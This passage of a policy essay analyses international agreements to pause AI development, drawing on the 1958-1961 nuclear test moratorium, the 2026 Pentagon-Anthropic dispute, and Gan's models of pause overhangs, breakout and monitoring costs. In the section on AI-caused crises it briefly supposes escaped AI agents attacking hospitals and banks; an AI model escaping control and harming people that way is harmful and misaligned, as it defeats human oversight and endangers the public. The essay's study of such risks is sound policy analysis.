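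Part of the design is also out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted AI development to stop before AI could automate much of AI research, because after that point a treaty would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. AI agents already do a good deal of the research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so a treaty signed now would need those extra controls, which Scher and colleagues expected to be more invasive. It would also need a plan for breakout, in which a country suddenly leaves the treaty and rapidly advances its AI.

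Neither government is close to signing such a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest approaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, and the incident channel could be an early step. But at the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

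## Holding AI below its potential during a crisis

Any agreement to slow AI has to hold through the first crisis in which a more capable AI would be useful. The crisis may be a war or the fear that a rival is close to a breakthrough, which makes it tempting to use abilities that have been held back. It may also be an accident caused by AI that nobody can quickly contain, in which case developers try to keep their systems at their current level of capability.

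A company can hold AI below its potential by restricting how people use a finished model or by not training a better one. It can lift restrictions on use within hours because the model already exists. If it has held off on training, it must first train the better model, which takes too long to help much in a crisis that lasts a few weeks.

The temptation may also be weaker than it seems. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which experts worked through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan with a hypothetical AI adviser. The experts wanted to know the reasons for the system's recommendations and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room, so using it could have slowed their decisions. Chivvis and Kavanagh think that officials' earlier experience with a system could be decisive, and officials would have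 the least experience with a model withheld until the crisis. This applies less to a hacking model, because officials can judge it by whether it gets into an enemy's network.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

For almost three years the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, though no treaty required it. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to withhold American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. A week later, Eisenhower complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet Union was still testing. The Americans held back anyway, and the Soviet Union soon stopped its tests.

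After that, each government renewed its pause in nuclear testing by announcement. In 1959 the United States and Britain extended their suspensions to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union said it would not test until another country did. As Time pointed out, the Americans then had to either let the suspension continue or accept the bad publicity of testing first.

Some Americans wanted the United States to be the first to resume nuclear testing. *Time* reported that Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, argued on television for resuming tests, perhaps underground. In December the physicist Harold Brown advised the head of the Atomic Energy Commission to resume testing because foolproof detection was impossible, according to a summary in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

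*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (Eisenhower, 1959) announced that the formal US commitment not to test nuclear weapons would expire on 31 December. The United States would then be free to test but would announce any resumption first, and it would continue its weapons research and laboratory experiments. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all refrained from testing for another 20 months. France, which had made no such commitment, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

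The moratorium ended during the Berlin crisis. In June 1961 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev renewed his demand that Western troops leave the city, and in August East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September. In a speech published as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (The White House, 1962), President Kennedy counted more than 40 Soviet tests in two months and said that secret preparations had gone on "for many months". If he was right, the preparations began before the Wall and perhaps before the crisis, so the crisis may have affected only the timing of the tests.

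The United States was less ready. On 16 August its air force had disbanded the unit that supported atmospheric tests. Kennedy approved underground tests on 5 September, but American atmospheric tests didn't resume until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet ones.

By Kennedy's count, the Soviet series raised the number of Soviet tests of about a megaton or more from 16 to 30. The United States had carried out 20. He admitted that the series had not given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority, but he thought another one might if the West stood still. He was defending his decision to test, so he had a reason to stress the danger. Khrushchev replied that American atmospheric tests would force the Soviet Union to test again, according to N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *Soviet Threat To Resume Tests*.

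Kennedy promised never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium" on nuclear tests. He also rejected another moratorium with American laboratories on standby. He said it was impossible to keep top scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen, which was too strong. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground, where they were hardest to detect, and the United States set up a programme to stay ready for atmospheric testing in case the treaty failed.

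The moratorium held back one part of weapons development for longer than any AI company has paused. It failed when only one side had prepared to resume.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A training run is harder to detect from other countries than a large atmospheric explosion, because a data centre training a model looks the same from outside as one serving customers. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would therefore need inspectors inside the buildings.

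A country might not need secrecy to prepare to break an AI pause. The Soviet Union had to hide its preparations for nuclear tests because a test site has no innocent use, but AI companies can openly buy chips to serve customers and later use them for training. Their engineers would also stay in practice by working on products, so Kennedy's problem with idle scientists would be smaller. This could speed up both cheating and the response to it.

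Each nuclear power already had a large arsenal in 1958, and halting tests left it intact. A government that fears a rival's breakthrough in AI has less reason to feel safe with the systems it has. Governments also owned the bombs, whereas commercial firms lead AI development. Chivvis and Kavanagh note that having firms in the lead makes it much harder to agree on rules.

### The Pentagon's demand

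In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which was already using Anthropic's Claude models, demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results that spring.

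Anthropic kept its limits, but the government could use other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. OpenAI said that its agreement ruled out the same uses, though critics doubted that the wording was as strict. A supplier's limit applies only to its own product, so it would restrain an army only if every supplier with a good enough model had the same limit, or if a law imposed it.

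The dispute was about how AI could be used. Nobody asked Anthropic to train a stronger model or to hold one back, so the dispute can't show what would happen if a government at war wanted a company to resume training. It does show how much pressure a government is willing to put on an AI company over a much smaller refusal.

In the same month, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with the weaker version described earlier. It was willing to lose an important customer over how its models were used, but it was not willing to commit to falling behind its rivals.

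### The rival AI deployment problem

Suppose a government has strong evidence that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and fears what the rival will do with it. This is the "rival AI deployment problem". The government can accept the deployment, seek an agreement before it happens, or threaten coercion.

Acquiescence avoids a conflict but lets the rival decide how careful to be. Great powers rarely accept a threat to their position, but the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building atomic and then hydrogen bombs.

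An agreement could forbid deployment until the developer had shown that its system was safe, and could limit what the system was used for. Medical research would be easy to accept, but physics research would be harder because it could lead to new weapons as well as new sources of energy. Each side would also have to prove that it was complying, and two years is a short time to arrange that. The Geneva talks had gone through 353 sessions by March 1962 without producing a nuclear test ban.

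Coercion ranges from sanctions to sabotage to military strikes, and Iran's nuclear programme has faced all three. Sanctions helped bring about an agreement in 2015, which the United States left in 2018. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Sabotage and strikes mostly delay a programme, and they would be far more dangerous against a country with nuclear weapons.

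American chip controls on China are a mild form of coercion. They could support an agreement by giving the United States something to offer, but they could also convince China that an agreement was a trap. Of the three responses, only an agreement would hold both sides' AI below its potential, so it looks like the least bad one if the two sides can verify it.

### When AI causes the crisis

After an AI accident, a developer has its own reasons to stop, because the danger comes from its systems. OpenAI halted parts of its training twice in 2026 without waiting for a rival to stop or for a treaty. Both halts ended within about two weeks, once the company thought it had fixed the problem.

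Pausing development may not be enough, because existing systems can remain dangerous during a pause, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Developers may have to make their systems temporarily less capable by removing internet access and tools or reverting to an older version. This is much easier than preventing a capability from being developed, as long as the developer still controls the system.

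The same emergency can also create demand for stronger AI. If escaped agents were attacking hospitals and banks, defenders would want the best available model to find and repair security flaws. Bostrom lists among the costs of a pause that it can prolong the danger from existing AI when more advanced AI could have reduced it. A sensible halt would therefore exempt defensive work, which would give companies an incentive to describe a lot of other work as defence.

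An accident in one country can also become an outside crisis for another. If American companies stopped after an accident, a foreign rival might see a chance to catch up, which would give American officials a new reason to resume. The experts in Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop found it very hard to judge an opponent's intentions when they didn't know whether a person or an AI was making its decisions. A government could therefore easily mistake a malfunction for an attack.

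### What a two-year pause gains

If companies keep adding chips during a pause, they can put all of them into research when it ends. This overhang speeds up the development that follows, so the pause delays advanced AI by less time than it lasts.

In Gan's takeoff model, computing power doubles every six months and research capacity every 12. For a rough calculation, suppose everyone pauses for 24 months at the start of the 18-month takeoff period and then resumes at full speed.

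1. Without a pause, 18 months of growth multiply research capacity by 2^1.5, or 2.83. The research done in that time is proportional to the increase, which is 1.83.
2. After the pause, computing power is 16 times as large, so research starts four times as fast.
3. The same amount of research now needs capacity to grow by only 1.83/4, or 46%.
4. That takes 12 × log₂(1.46), or about 6.5 months.

A 24-month pause delays the end of the takeoff period by about 12.5 months, from month 18 to month 30.5. This is a calculation from the model, not a forecast. A six-month pause would delay the end by only 2.4 months. A five-year pause would delay it by 43 months, but the whole takeoff period would then take a single month once the pause ended.

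The result changes a lot if governments also limit the growth of computing power. The same formula gives these figures for a two-year pause:

| Growth in computing power | Takeoff period after the pause | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months throughout | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| Doubles every 12 months during the pause, then every 6 | 11.2 months | 17.2 months |
| Stops during the pause, then doubles every 6 months | 18 months | 24 months |
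| Stops until the takeoff period is over | 31.7 months | 37.7 months |

The first row could be too pessimistic, because companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't train better models. It could also be too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that nobody discovers better training methods during the pause, and any such methods would add to the overhang.

Bostrom worries that the burst after a pause could be riskier than steady progress, partly because people would have had less chance to learn from weaker systems. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that the safety research done during the pause matters more. If two rival countries both pause for 24 months and keep working on safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 7%. But these figures apply only if the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff period. If it lasts until the second country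 has finished too, the chance of catastrophe is 79% with the pause and 99% without it.

### How long an agreement can hold

An agreement can deter a breakout only if the other side has time to notice and respond. Gan calculates how that time shrinks during a pause that both countries observe.

The follower in the model starts six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it gets most of its early progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. But its stock of chips grows during the pause, so if it starts to cheat after two years, it needs less than half as long to catch up, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed.

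Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and nobody responds in time. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, a country that cheats can expect about 2.5, which is no more than it would get by keeping the agreement. When the follower can catch up faster, inspectors have to check more often to keep that chance at 32%. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing, and won't spend more than that on monitoring.

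| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at about month 19, and after that the countries have no reason to keep the agreement. The date depends on values that Gan chose for illustration and on how similar the rivals are. A follower that is six months behind, has as many chips as the leader and has nothing left to learn from it could catch up in 4.4 months. At the same monitoring cost, no agreement with that follower could start.

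If the follower cheats from the first day of a three-year pause and the leader doesn't respond, the follower moves ahead, but the leader still completes the takeoff period first after it resumes. A breakout is therefore worthwhile mainly for someone who can use a temporary lead, as a government in the middle of an outside crisis might. Gan's values are fixed, but a crisis would raise the value of breaking out, and an agreement that was stable in calm times could fail within months.

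### What would make restraint last

Early warning helps a country answer a breakout only if it can act quickly. If the leader needs one month to restart its research, Gan's agreement lasts until about month 15 instead of 19, and if it needs two, until about month 11. With a delay like the almost eight months that the United States needed in 1961 and 1962, the agreement could not begin. Gan also assumes that every report of cheating is true, but a false alarm during a real crisis could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. Even at the 32% chance of detection that makes cheating unattractive, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success.

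Caps on hardware do more than any other measure to both reduce the overhang and keep the response time from shrinking. But hospitals, businesses and safety researchers use the same chips, and a cap would leave them all with fewer than they could have had. A cap also does not stop algorithms from improving. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, at which point nobody could control them.

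Shared monitoring would make each side's restraint visible to the other. In Gan's model, the agreement could last until about month 32 if monitoring cost half as much, but there would be no agreement if it cost twice as much. The security risk of monitoring, which the model leaves out, may matter more than the money. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a new model may also learn how to attack it.

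The parties also have to agree on how the pause ends. In 1959 Eisenhower promised only to announce any resumption of nuclear tests in advance, and the Soviet Union gave no useful notice before it resumed testing in 1961. Short terms that both sides can renew would help, because a cheater gains little if the other side is due to restart before the cheater can catch up. But both sides would also know when to be ready to resume development at full speed. A pause that ends only when safety research reaches some standard avoids that problem, but the parties may never agree that the standard has been met, and a temporary halt could become permanent.

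A limit on speed after the restart could remove much of the overhang. Under the replay rule in Gan's paper on risk ceilings, a company that resumes after two years could repeat the original 18 months of progress with about 3% of its computing power instead of 50%. If everyone kept to 3%, the pause would gain the full 24 months even without a cap on chips. But companies would be most tempted to break the limit at that point, because each would have about 32 times the computing power it was allowed to use for capability research.

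The threat to resume also has to be believable. When Gan uses the model's estimate that a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, a country that discovers cheating at the start would rather keep waiting than race. The cheater knows this, so the threat does not deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and the agreement can hold from month 6 to month 10. The countries that fear AI most, and so have the most reason to agree to a pause, would therefore find it hardest to enforce one at first.
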